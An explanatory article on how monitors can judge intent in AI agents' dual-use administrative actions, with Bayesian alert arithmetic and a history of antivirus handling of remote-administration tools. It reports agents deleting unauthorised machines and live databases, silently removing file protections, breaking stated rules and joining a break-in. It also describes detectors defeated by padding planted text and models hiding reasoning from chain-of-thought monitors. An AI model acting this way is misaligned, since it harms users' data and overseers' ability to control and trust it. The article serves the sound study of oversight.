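# Judging intent when an AI agent's actions look like ordinary system administration

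## Why can the same administrative action be harmless or harmful?

System administration is the routine work of keeping computers and networks running. Administrators install software, create accounts, change who may read or alter a file, copy data between machines and delete what nobody needs. Intruders do these things too, often with the same programs, because the powers used to maintain a computer can also be used to take it over. AI agents now do a growing share of this work. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools, such as a command line, a browser or a cloud account. Each action it takes through a tool, such as running one shell command, is a tool call. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in an afternoon, and few people will read them all, so companies that run agents often add a monitor, which is a program, often itself a language model, that reviews an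 agent's actions and allows, blocks or reports them. Monitoring is difficult because the same command can be used for maintenance or for an attack.

A programmer who types `git push origin main` sends the current version of a project to a copy on another computer. The word "origin" is a nickname for an address stored in a settings file on the programmer's machine. The push is routine if that address is the team's private repository (an online store for code), but it publishes the team's code if the repository is public. Whether the push is harmful depends on who can read the destination, which the command doesn't show. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a monitor for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before a push runs. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive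 failed, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the monitor blocked it.

The harm done by a mass deletion depends on whether anyone still needs the data and whether another copy exists. File names are a poor guide to either. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. One file, `.env.old`, looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the passwords for the live system. Three of the four coding agents in the paper's illustration deleted it.

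The same command can add a new colleague to a computer's administrators or give an intruder a way back in. Whether it is harmful depends on who will hold the account, whether someone authorized to grant that access asked for it, and how much access they asked for. In another of Anthropic's internal incidents, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records for a legitimate recipient, but Claude chose a role with full control of the whole cloud account.

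A help desk installs a remote-access service so that a technician can see and control an employee's screen. A thief can get the same access by persuading the employee to run the same installer. The two cases differ in who gets remote access and whether the machine's owner agreed to it.

These are all dual-use actions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses that can't be told apart from the action alone. A program can easily check some of the missing facts, such as whether a repository is public or whether a backup exists. Other facts, such as what a manager agreed to in a corridor, may not be recorded anywhere on the computer.

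### Four questions inside "was this malicious?"

People who ask whether an action was malicious usually want to know several things at once: what the requester wanted, what the agent was pursuing, whether someone entitled to allow the action had allowed it, and what the action did. Purpose is the end an action serves, such as freeing disk space or stealing a customer list. Intent is the purpose a particular person or system has, so a user and an agent can have different intents behind one command. Authorisation is permission from someone entitled to give it, and it can be missing even when everybody means well. Philosophers dispute whether an AI model has purposes in the way a person does, but a monitor can leave that open and treat the goal that best explains the agent's actions and written reasoning as its intent.

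OpenAI's system card (a published safety report) for its GPT-5.6 models describes a case from 2026. A user authorised an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the card. The agent could not find those names where it looked. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

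The user wanted a clean-up and, as far as OpenAI's summary shows, so did the agent. But nobody had given permission to touch machines 5, 6 and 7, and the deletions did damage that may have been permanent. A monitor built to detect malice would have had no grounds to stop them, but one built to check authorisation would have, provided it compared the names of the machines with those the user had given. If the user had instead named machines 5, 6 and 7 to spite a colleague whose work was on them, the agent would have run the same deletions simply by following instructions. The harm would then have been the user's aim, and whether the deletions were authorised would have depended on who owned the machines.

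Researchers who measure agents' conduct have tended to judge actions by permission and effect, which they can check, and to leave motive out. Qu and colleagues call an operation overeager if the user's prompt neither explicitly nor implicitly authorises it and it either changes something in the environment or reads from a list of sensitive places fixed in advance, such as the folder that holds a user's login keys. They do not count intent that the agent never acts on. Anthropic took a similar approach when it graded sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It used one scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and another for how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which separated damage the user had ordered from damage the agent had chosen.

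The word "implicitly" is hard to apply. Someone who asks for a deployment has presumably also agreed to its usual steps, but it may be unclear which steps those are. According to OpenAI, its models go wrong partly by "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". The automated approval check in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* makes the opposite assumption. It treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not cover deleting a batch of them. Most human colleagues work somewhere between these two defaults.

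Users could settle many such cases by writing down the limits, which agents do respond to. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one stated what the user consented to. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without that statement and in none with it. Most real requests lack such a statement, since people rarely list what is off limits.

### How an agent comes to do harm

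Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it oversteps while trying to help, it misjudges what the action will affect, planted instructions hijack it, or it pursues a goal of its own. The list should also include a user who directs the agent to do harm. Anthropic's monitor treats the user's messages as the source of permission, so the omission is understandable, but an intruder can write those messages too. Each cause leaves different evidence, which may appear in the user's messages, the material the agent has read, its actions, or its chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it acts.

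When a malicious user gives the orders, the evidence of intent is mostly about the user: the wording of the request, the history of the account, and the user's connection to the target. The agent's reasoning may show no sign of malice, because an agent that believes it is testing its owner's network will reason like a tester. A justification in the conversation is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can type one. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

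In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page, a file or the output of a tool, and the agent takes it for an order. The user is innocent and the attacker never appears in the conversation. A monitor may see only that the agent reads something and then abruptly does something that has little to do with its task, though with access to the same material it may also find the planted text. But such a sudden change does not prove that anyone meant harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model also posted them to a public GitHub repository because it followed the public rules of the benchmark it was working on. The people who wrote those rules were just telling contestants where to send their entries.

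When an agent misjudges an effect, its reasoning typically contains a false belief, such as that a shared resource is a test copy, and its action would have been fine if the belief were true. In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, founder of the course site DataTalks.Club, used Claude Code to move a site to new servers. The agent ran destructive commands in Terraform, a tool that builds and dismantles cloud systems from written descriptions. According to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), it deleted the live system and its backups. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the agent had been trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake, and that Amazon's cloud service was able to restore the data. Removing duplicates is routine, but it caused harm here because the commands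 were aimed at the wrong resources.

Other cases are harder to classify. In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds. It had been doing a routine task in a staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch and, Notebookcheck reports, did not stop to ask. The agent may have misjudged the effect of its action, overstepped its authority, or both. Live Science's headline quoted its later confession, "I violated every principle I was given." The confession does little to show which explanation is right, because an accused model will generate a plausible account of its motives that may not match what produced the action.

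An agent's action is overeager when it is meant to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorised. Such an action involves no hostile reasoning, and its log can look like competent work. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and had a second model play the user and continue each one, steering it towards a temptation. In one set-up, the task required changing a file that turned out to be read-only. The three agents tested got round the lock, or tried to, in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. One agent, running GPT-5.6 Terra, found that an ordinary permission change failed, correctly identified a deliberate protection on the file, removed it and carried on. It described each step as a routine repair and never told the user that it had removed a safeguard.

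The figure of 87 to 94 overstates the misconduct, since a read-only error may only mean that a permission has broken. So Lim and Neo ran the sessions again with a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Two of the agents stopped doing so entirely. The third, Kimi K3, still broke the rule in 13 sessions, and in one of them it called the rule a "hard constraint" in its reasoning before looking for a way around it. The same permission change is much stronger evidence of misconduct once a rule forbids it. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database after the user had explicitly withheld permission, during what Fortune (2025) reports was a "code and action freeze".

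How often agents overstep depends heavily on the tasks tested. *SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, in scenarios designed to elicit it. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) reports replaying 54,218 tasks from its own staff and flagging 34 responses, or 0.063%, for conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 such flags on the same tasks. OpenAI's criterion is stricter and its count excludes whatever its monitor missed, but ordinary staff tasks are much closer than SNARE's scenarios to what a working monitor has to review.

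An agent pursuing its own goal might reveal it only through a series of steps that serve a purpose nobody assigned, and it might try to hide them. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that belong to "a broader misaligned plan", and reports that only false positives and synthetic tests have ever triggered it. Anthropic wrote of agents pursuing their own goals that "we don't currently see this in practice", but that was before July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents joined the attack knowing it was out of bounds. Those agents stated their motives in their chains of thought, but later models may be less likely to do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6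 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there, which makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of innocent intent.

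## How much does the action itself reveal about purpose?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much a monitor can learn about purpose from a command. It is simplest in odds. If 1 action in 10,000 is hostile, the odds that a given action is hostile are 1 to 9,999 before the monitor looks at it. The monitor then observes something, such as the text of the command, and multiplies:

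odds after = odds before × P(observation | hostile) / P(observation | harmless)

The likelihood ratio is P(observation | hostile), the probability of the observation if the action is hostile, divided by P(observation | harmless), its probability if the action is harmless. A ratio of 20 multiplies the odds of hostility by 20, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose that 1 in 500 of an administrator's commands adds an account to the administrators' group, and that the same is true of an intruder's commands. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so seeing such a command does not help a monitor, however capable, tell which of them ran it. A more capable monitor might notice that the new account's name matches no employee, but that is a separate observation with its own ratio. Tests of AI agents have the same problem. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points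 to three major benchmarks in which the same text is a legitimate request in one context and an attack in another.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

When attacks are rare, most of a monitor's alerts can be false even if each one is strong evidence of hostility. If a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them hostile, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate will raise 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. Each alert has a likelihood ratio of 90, which raises the odds that an action is hostile from 1:9,999 to about 1:111. Most people greatly overestimate the share of real alerts because they overlook the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

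Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this arithmetic to programs that search a network's records for signs of a break-in. In its example, a small installation had 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion touched ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 was hostile. Even a detector that caught every intrusion had to limit false alarms to about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The detection rate affected this share much less. With false alarms at 1 in 100,000, cutting detection from 100% to 70% lowered the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

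Axelsson also doubted that staff would keep responding to alarms if many were false. Studies of control rooms, such as those in power stations and paper mills, suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. Nobody had yet run such experiments with computer security staff. The figure of two intrusions a day was an assumption.

Test results can hide how often a detector's alerts would be wrong in practice, because test sets contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of the detectors they trained themselves was a simple statistical model that used counts of the tools an agent had called and a few summary features of the session. It ranked an attacked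 session above a harmless one about 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were attacked, only 7.6% of its alerts would be right. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar drop for a detector of failed agent runs. At least 97% of its flags were right in tests where 87% of the runs had failed, but only about 6% would be right if 1% of runs failed.

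The likelihood ratio also depends on what the harmless work looks like. The simple model in Abbasi and colleagues' study flagged 77% of attacked sessions, 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. An alert multiplies the odds of an attack by about 6.5 if the alternative is ordinary work, but only by about 2 if the alternative is a hard negative. Hard negatives are probably unusually common in system administration, so a detector tested on email and shopping tasks is likely to do worse there.

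### When is it worth blocking?

A monitor whose alerts are mostly wrong can still be worth having, depending on what its mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that an action is hostile, given everything the monitor knows. Let B be the cost of blocking a harmless action and H the harm from letting a hostile one pass. Passing the action costs pH on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. Blocking is cheaper when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

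p > B / (B + H)

If a wrong block wastes $50 of someone's time and a wrong pass does $1,000,000 of damage, the threshold for blocking is 50/1,000,050, or about 0.00005. The hostile share in the example above is 0.0001, about twice the threshold. The monitor should therefore block all actions that give it no evidence about intent either way. A company whose agents did only such work would have to stop using them.

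The table applies these costs to the example. The last row is for a monitor that prompts a person to confirm every action, assuming that each prompt costs $1 of attention and that people refuse 90% of hostile actions and approve all harmless ones.

| Policy | Harmless actions blocked | Hostile actions passed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 0 | 10 | $10,000,000 |
| Block everything | 99,990 | 0 | about $5,000,000 |
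| Block only what the monitor flags | about 1,000 | 1 | about $1,050,000 |
| Ask about everything | 0 | 1 | $1,100,000 |

Blocking only the flagged actions saves almost $4 million a day compared with blocking everything, even though more than 99% of the flags are wrong. The saving comes from letting the unflagged actions go ahead, which is acceptable because only about 1 in 99,000 of them is hostile, below the threshold.

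These dollar figures are invented, and real ones vary from action to action. If the worst outcome costs $100, the threshold rises to one-third and the monitor should allow almost everything. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that the threshold should depend mainly on whether the action can be undone. They also show that a block can do far more harm than a few minutes' delay. In their example, an assistant agent has paid a holding deposit on a flat when the letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history. A security monitor correctly halts the process, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

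Asking the user first would have left that choice open. If a question costs C and the person refuses a share q of hostile actions, asking costs C + p(1 − q)H on average. With the figures above and p at 0.0001, the average cost is $100 for passing an action, $50 for blocking it and $11 for asking. A cheap question is therefore better than passing or blocking for the actions on which the monitor has the least information. For flagged actions, where p is close to 0.01, asking would cost far more than blocking because people wrongly approve 10% of hostile actions.

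The advantage depends on q. If people refused only half of the hostile actions, asking would cost $51 and blocking would be slightly cheaper. When planted text has hijacked an agent, an innocent user has a fair chance of spotting the strange request. When the user is the attacker, q is zero unless the question goes to somebody else. Frequent questions also lower q, because people who see many warnings learn to approve them without reading, which Bhatia and Neuman call "warning fatigue". Nobody would read 100,000 questions a day, so the last row of the table can't be achieved in practice.

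The formula also needs a trustworthy value for p. Bhatia and Neuman point out that a system can check afterwards whether an action stayed within budget, but it can never directly observe what the user wanted. They consider user feedback a poor substitute because it measures what people will tolerate. They are right about subtle mismatches between a request and its result. They may be too pessimistic about hostile actions, since investigators sometimes establish what an intruder was after, and a monitor's designers can calibrate against those cases.

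### Moving the ratio away from 1

When a command is as common in attacks as in ordinary work, giving a ratio of 1, a monitor can also consider the agent's other actions. Creating an account, compressing a customer database, uploading a file to a new address and deleting logs are each routine, but few maintenance jobs include all four. If each step were five times as common in attacks as in ordinary work, and the steps were independent, the combined ratio would be 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 625. But steps are seldom independent. A move to a new server could explain the account, the archive and the upload together, so multiplying their ratios would greatly overstate the evidence of an attack.

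Abbasi and colleagues' results suggest how much the sequence of tool calls can add. Their simple model's alerts had a likelihood ratio of about 4 across all harmless sessions, including hard negatives. A neural network that read the tool calls in order reached about 15, although it caught fewer attacks (68% versus 77%). Part of the gain may come from the network's greater flexibility.

Neither detector was robust. When the researchers added 1,200 characters of padding to the attacker's planted text, the network caught no attacks and the simple model caught 3%. Both had relied partly on the length of what the agent read, which an attacker controls. The simple model had looked informative on the data it was built for, but on a different benchmark it flagged 22.5% of hijacked sessions and 22.4% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1.

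Waiting to see a longer sequence of actions is also risky, because the harm may come first. An agent deleted PocketOS's database and backups in nine seconds.

Facts from outside the session can help reveal intent sooner. Suppose that 80% of an administrator's account changes match an approved request in the company's ticket system, and that 1% of an intruder's do. A matching ticket then divides the odds of hostility by 80, while a missing ticket multiplies them by only about 5 (99% divided by 20%), because administrators often make changes without an approved request. Security teams use many such signals, including the time of day and the machine a connection comes from.

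The context has to bear on authorisation, however. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) considers a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look the number up, so outside material influences the transfer, just as it would if planted text had redirected the money. In tests on matched pairs of authorised and unauthorised actions, a threshold on a single score missed most of the unauthorised actions when it was set to avoid flagging the authorised ones. *AIRGuard* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' actions, notes that an email address can be valid and appear in a document the agent was asked to read, yet belong to someone who should not receive the message. Its test is whether the task and the company's policy justify the effect of the action.

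### Purpose as part of a plan

To apply that test, a monitor needs some account of the task's purpose. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) starts from the user's stated request and leaves out the user's mental state. The monitor still has to decide whether a particular step serves that request.

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, developed a formal way to decide what an action is for in hospitals, where US privacy rules allow staff to use medical records for treatment but not for gossip. On their account, an action is for a purpose if and only if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose as fully as possible. A test that finds nothing can still have been for diagnosis, because the definition depends on the plan rather than the outcome. Their main example is a hospital physician who X-rays a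 patient and sends the record to a private practice for further analysis. The physician owns the practice, so the motive could be treatment or profit.

They model the situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of planning under uncertainty. It lists the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. Here the reward measures how well the action serves one purpose. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of taking action a in state s, and acting as well as possible afterwards, is:

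Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

The value of a state, V(s), is the largest Q available there.

In the example, the X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise the physician has to send it to the practice, whose test succeeds 80% of the time. Only a diagnosis has value for treatment, and it is worth 12. The discount factor γ is 0.9. With a clear X-ray, diagnosing at once is worth 12, while sending the X-ray first delays the diagnosis and is worth 0.9 × 12, or 10.8. Sending a clear X-ray is therefore not part of any optimal plan for treatment. With an unclear X-ray, sending it is the best option and is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12, or 8.64.

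The audit algorithm takes such a model and a log of what the person did, and works in three steps:

1. It checks that the log is possible under the model, which includes checking that the person always did the same thing in the same state.
2. It computes V for every state.
3. It goes through the logged actions and reports a mismatch if one has a Q below V, so that something better was available, or if an action other than stopping has a Q of zero or less.

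The condition about zero catches actions that neither help nor delay treatment, such as sending the record after the diagnosis. A mismatch with a purpose means that nobody planning optimally for that purpose would have produced the log. A mismatch with treatment therefore proves a violation if records may be used only for treatment, and a mismatch with profit proves compliance if records may not be used for profit. Without a mismatch, the audit is inconclusive.

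In terms of Bayes' rule, the algorithm looks for behaviour that has zero probability under the permitted purpose. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is too strict for people. It would also be too strict for AI agents, which retry failed commands and open files they turn out not to need. A less strict method, from the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, uses a similar model to estimate how probable each possible goal is, given how efficiently the actions pursue it. Tschantz and colleagues discuss this as the work closest to their own. It is more useful for a monitor because it treats clumsy behaviour as weak evidence of another purpose instead of proof.

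Either method needs a model of what else the person or agent could have done. In a test with 625 states, a single run of Tschantz and colleagues' unoptimised program took about 4 to 70 minutes on a laptop of the time. Computers are faster now, but an agent at a command line has practically unlimited options, and someone would still have to list them and specify how well each serves the task.

The definition matches how most people use the word "purpose". Tschantz and colleagues gave 187 online respondents a hospital policy that allowed staff to share records with a specialist only for treatment, followed by four short stories. When a case worker shared a record as part of a plan to treat the patient and the treatment failed, 95% said the worker had obeyed the policy. When the plan was to cut costs and the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the worker had broken it and 24% said the worker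 had obeyed it. Some of the 24% seem to have reasoned that a worker who wanted to treat the patient would have done the same thing. Unlike a monitor, the respondents were told the worker's goal outright, which may have nudged them towards thinking about plans.

The method can't distinguish between two purposes when the same action is best for both. Suppose a physician profits from each referral. When an X-ray is unclear, sending it on is the best action for both treatment and profit. The log would be the same under either purpose, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the physician has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability".

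They go further and say that the physician's whole strategy is optimal for both purposes. That isn't quite right under the rewards they give, because a physician interested only in profit would refer the clear X-rays too. Over 100 patients, a physician concerned with treatment would make about 10 referrals and one concerned only with profit would make 100. A long record could therefore expose a greedy physician when a single referral could not, unless that physician was careful to refer only the unclear cases.

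Tschantz and colleagues are not much troubled by this, since such a person is "still doing the right things even if for the wrong reasons". That is reasonable when the patient needed the referral. It is less reassuring in system administration, where an intruder and an administrator may both have reason to copy a database. They differ in what they do with the copy afterwards, perhaps on a machine the monitor can't see.

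People also often have several purposes at once. An earlier version of the work, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), describes a traveller from Philadelphia with a business meeting in New York and a lecture to give in Washington. Driving to either city would be cheaper, but only flying leaves time for both. With just one event to attend, the traveller would have driven. If purpose is judged by what the traveller would have done otherwise, each flight counts as being for both events, and the lecture's organisers seem to owe the fare to New York. Tschantz and colleagues found no satisfactory way to resolve this. The same difficulty arises when an agent under a deadline deletes a whole folder instead of checking each file. The deletion serves the clean-up, but the agent used such a crude method because of the deadline.

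Tschantz and colleagues see a good case for rules that ignore motive, because an auditor often can't rule out a hidden one. A hospital can forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first, and accept that this will sometimes delay an honest referral.

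## How did antivirus companies classify remote-administration programs?

Antivirus companies had to deal with dual-use software in the late 1990s. Their products worked mainly by searching for signatures, patterns of bytes that identify a known file. A signature can show which program a file is, but not whether a technician or a thief installed it, so a company had to report every copy of a program or ignore them all. That choice was easy for viruses, which hardly anyone wants, but hard for remote-administration programs, which let a person at one computer control another.

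A remote-administration program has a server, which runs on the computer being controlled, and a client, which runs on the controller's computer. Companies bought products such as Symantec's pcAnywhere so that support staff could repair computers remotely. A remote access trojan (RAT) is malware that gives an intruder the same kind of control.

### Back Orifice and the argument about stealth

In August 1998 the hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice, a free program for controlling computers that ran Windows 95 or 98. It could record keystrokes, capture the screen, copy files and list stored passwords. Microsoft (1998) complained that the group sometimes described it as an administrative tool and sometimes as proof of a weakness in Windows. It said customers who wanted remote control could buy it from "reputable vendors". Cult of the Dead Cow (1998) replied that the program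 used only documented Windows functions and could do only what the person at the keyboard could do with the right software. The group also objected to trusting software just because a large company had written it.

A year later Cult of the Dead Cow announced a successor, Back Orifice 2000. The group advertised it as "a best-of-breed network administration tool" and added that it might force Microsoft to make Windows more secure. Two days before the planned release, Microsoft (1999) published an interview with Jason Garms, a product manager for Windows security. Garms had not seen the new program but, judging by the old one, said that it had "no legitimate purpose" except to expose users' machines. Garms conceded that it gave much the same control as legitimate products, but objected that it was designed to hide and installed itself without asking or warning anyone. Garms thought only an intent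 to harm users could explain the hiding.

The hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow argued in *Don't Worry Windows Users, Everything Will BO2K* (1999) that if hiding from the user proved malice, Microsoft should recall its own Systems Management Server and antivirus companies should detect it. Companies used that product to run their Windows machines. The group quoted Microsoft's documentation, which showed that an administrator could set it so that a person at the controlled machine never saw or heard any sign of a remote session. Microsoft explained that some customers had demanded this, and told administrators to check company policy and local law before using it. In Back Orifice 2000, hiding was optional and off by default. The Register's *Microsoft, stealth bombing and the hacker challenge* (1999) sided with the hackers.

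The comparison refuted Garms's claim that hiding has only one explanation, but it did not show that the two products were alike in every respect. ITPro Today's *Back Orifice 2000* (1999) reported a hands-on test in which the reviewer could rename the running program after Internet Explorer and then hide it. A user could also attach it to any other program. pcAnywhere, by contrast, left traces all over the system. An employer might have a reason to watch a screen unseen, but it is harder to see why an administrator would need to hide a support tool inside another file. These features are fairly strong evidence of how the designers expected people to use Back Orifice 2000, but much weaker evidence of why a particular person installed it.

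In *Crypto-Gram*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) called the difference between Back Orifice and respectable remote-administration products "primarily marketing spin", then added "Well, not exactly", because Back Orifice had more subversive functions and was better at hiding. He saw the danger in a server installed without the knowledge or consent of the computer's owner. An antivirus signature can't determine whether the owner authorised the installation.

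### Kaspersky's rule

In September 2000 the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky proposed a rule, years before the industry's more detailed written criteria. Kaspersky's *A Backdoor or not a Backdoor?* (2000) asked why antivirus programs reported Back Orifice but not pcAnywhere, when both seemed to work in the same way. Its answer was that functionality does not decide the matter. Kaspersky looked instead at three other features:

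- **Installation.** A legitimate program shows windows and a licence agreement. A backdoor, Kaspersky's word for a program that allows unauthorised remote control, installs itself silently or displays something to distract the user.
- **Visibility.** A legitimate program shows an icon while it runs and almost always appears in the list of processes or services. A backdoor gives no sign of its presence.
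- **Removal.** A legitimate program has an uninstall option. The victim of a backdoor needs an antivirus program, or has to find and delete the files by hand.

An analyst can check all three by installing the program on a test machine, without knowing its developers' motives. The rule applies to both commercial and free software, and Kaspersky said it treated some programs sold as full commercial products as backdoors.

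Even a well-run installation by an ordinary IT department can fail all three tests and look like a backdoor to the person using the computer. A company that wants support software on 5,000 computers will usually install it over the network so that each employee doesn't have to accept a licence agreement. Administrators may hide the icon so that staff don't close the program, and they often prevent staff from uninstalling it.

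The three features are signs of the user's consent. On a home computer, the user and the owner are usually the same person, so they work fairly well. On an office computer, the employer is the owner and can, within the limits of local law, authorise software that the employee never sees. Schneier had written about the owner's consent, while Kaspersky wrote about what the user knew.

Hiding is still useful evidence, but its strength depends on where the program is running. Suppose intruders hide 95% of the copies they install. If a company's administrators hide 30% of theirs, a hidden copy has a likelihood ratio of about 3. If home users hide only 1% of theirs, the ratio is 95. These invented figures show why a single verdict on hidden programs would be too harsh for offices or too lenient for homes.

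The rule can also miss a hostile installation. If a thief persuades an employee to run the normal installer, the employee will still see the windows, the licence and the icon. Kaspersky did not explain how to judge a program that is visible by default but can be hidden.

Kaspersky also argued that missing a backdoor was worse than raising a false alarm. An alert would "hardly" confuse a user who knew about the program, it wrote, whereas ignoring an illegally installed backdoor would mean disregarding the user's security. But the disputes over NetBus Pro and Radmin showed that false alarms could do a good deal more harm than Kaspersky assumed. If they did as little harm as it assumed, a company should report every remote-administration program.

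### NetBus Pro

NetBus began as a RAT written in early 1998 by the Swedish programmer Carl-Fredrik Neikter, according to *NetBus 2.1, is it still a Trojan horse* (Kulakow, 2001). In versions up to 1.7, a victim who opened an attachment unknowingly started the server in the background. UltraAccess Networks then sold a new version, NetBus Pro, as a remote-administration tool for $15.

RenderMan, who campaigned for NetBus Pro on the website AntiAV.com, gives the fullest account of what followed. According to RenderMan's *Netbus Freed Of More Shackles*, written around September 2000, UltraAccess bought the technology and NetBus Pro was a rewrite. The program showed an icon unless someone with local access to the machine turned on its hidden mode. RenderMan argued that it now behaved like other legitimate products and that antivirus companies were punishing it for its name.

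In *Windows Backdoors Update II* (1999), an alert published on the day of NetBus Pro's release, the security company ISS acknowledged that the program notified users when it was installed and did not hide by default. But the program had an "Invisible Mode", and ISS warned that an attacker could easily modify the installer to conceal the installation too. ISS told readers how to delete the program if they found it on their machines "without permission". This advice depended on whether the installation was authorised, which a reader could check but antivirus software could not determine by matching a signature.

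RenderMan blames this alert for most antivirus companies' decision to detect NetBus Pro immediately, and objects that ISS called the program "infectious". The alert mentions "infected machines", but it doesn't use the word "infectious" or suggest that NetBus Pro spreads by itself.

Some early alarms came from misidentified software. In March 1999, McAfee's antivirus program wrongly reported that a test version of Adobe's Acrobat Reader contained NetBus Pro. The network engineer who raised the alarm in Wamsley (1999), *Adobe put Trojan horse in Acrobat*, believed Adobe had included it on purpose. McAfee's parent company, Network Associates, confirmed that its signature was wrong and said it had already corrected it. A better signature can prevent that kind of error, but antivirus companies still had to decide whether to flag genuine copies of NetBus Pro.

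In 2000 the antivirus companies began to change their minds. The Register's *McAfee anti-virus enables employee monitoring* (2000) reported in May that McAfee had decided to stop scanning for NetBus Pro. The article was scathing, which makes it useful confirmation of RenderMan's account. UltraAccess's chief executive, Judd Spence, argued that antivirus companies ignored many similar programs and pointed out that NetBus Pro cost less than a tenth as much as pcAnywhere. The Register asked both companies why a user might not want to know about a hidden server, and neither replied.

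Spence had shown that the companies were inconsistent. They could equally have fixed this by detecting pcAnywhere too, but they chose to detect less. RenderMan reports that Symantec and the Spanish company Panda also removed NetBus Pro from their lists, and that Network Associates kept detection only in its command-line product. Kulakow, who still considered the program a threat, confirmed in August 2001 that antivirus companies now treated version 2.1 as legitimate and did not look for it. Other security companies disagreed. Tenable's *NetBus 2.x Software Detection* (1999), an entry for a program that scans networks for weaknesses, called NetBus "potentially malicious" and advised removing it. Tenable was still updating the entry in 2018.

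RenderMan also accused the antivirus companies of protecting their own sales, because Symantec and Network Associates sold more expensive remote-administration products. The conflict of interest was real, at least for Symantec. But it doesn't show why either company detected NetBus Pro, and both later reversed their decisions though their commercial interest hadn't changed. NetBus's history as a RAT gave them another reason to detect it. RenderMan suggested that the companies also copied one another's lists, which would make their agreement weaker evidence because they hadn't judged the program independently.

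Kulakow tested the possible consequences of the reversals. With the system administrators' permission, Kulakow installed the NetBus server on a laptop at work, then e-mailed colleagues a copy disguised as the design program AutoCAD. About half the recipients responded. Kulakow recorded keystrokes on one machine, learned that its user administered a critical system, and waited until that person went to lunch. In the next half-hour Kulakow copied and removed files and changed settings, then restored the machine without anyone noticing. The antivirus software did not look for NetBus 2.1. Even if it had, it would have missed some copies, because many of the company's laptops had out-of-date signatures.

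False alarms could also do harm. In June 1999 two support workers at Health Waikato, a hospital organisation in New Zealand, reportedly lost their jobs over NetBus. One of them describes the events in Parkinson, *The New Zealand Situation*. The support team was cataloguing the software on 1,200 to 1,300 computers, and Parkinson thought NetBus might help them avoid visits to distant machines. Parkinson showed it to colleagues and a manager, who cautioned against using it further. A co-worker then installed the NetBus server on a colleague's computer as a joke. McAfee's program reported a Trojan, the colleague complained to another manager, and the employer dismissed both Parkinson and the co-worker.

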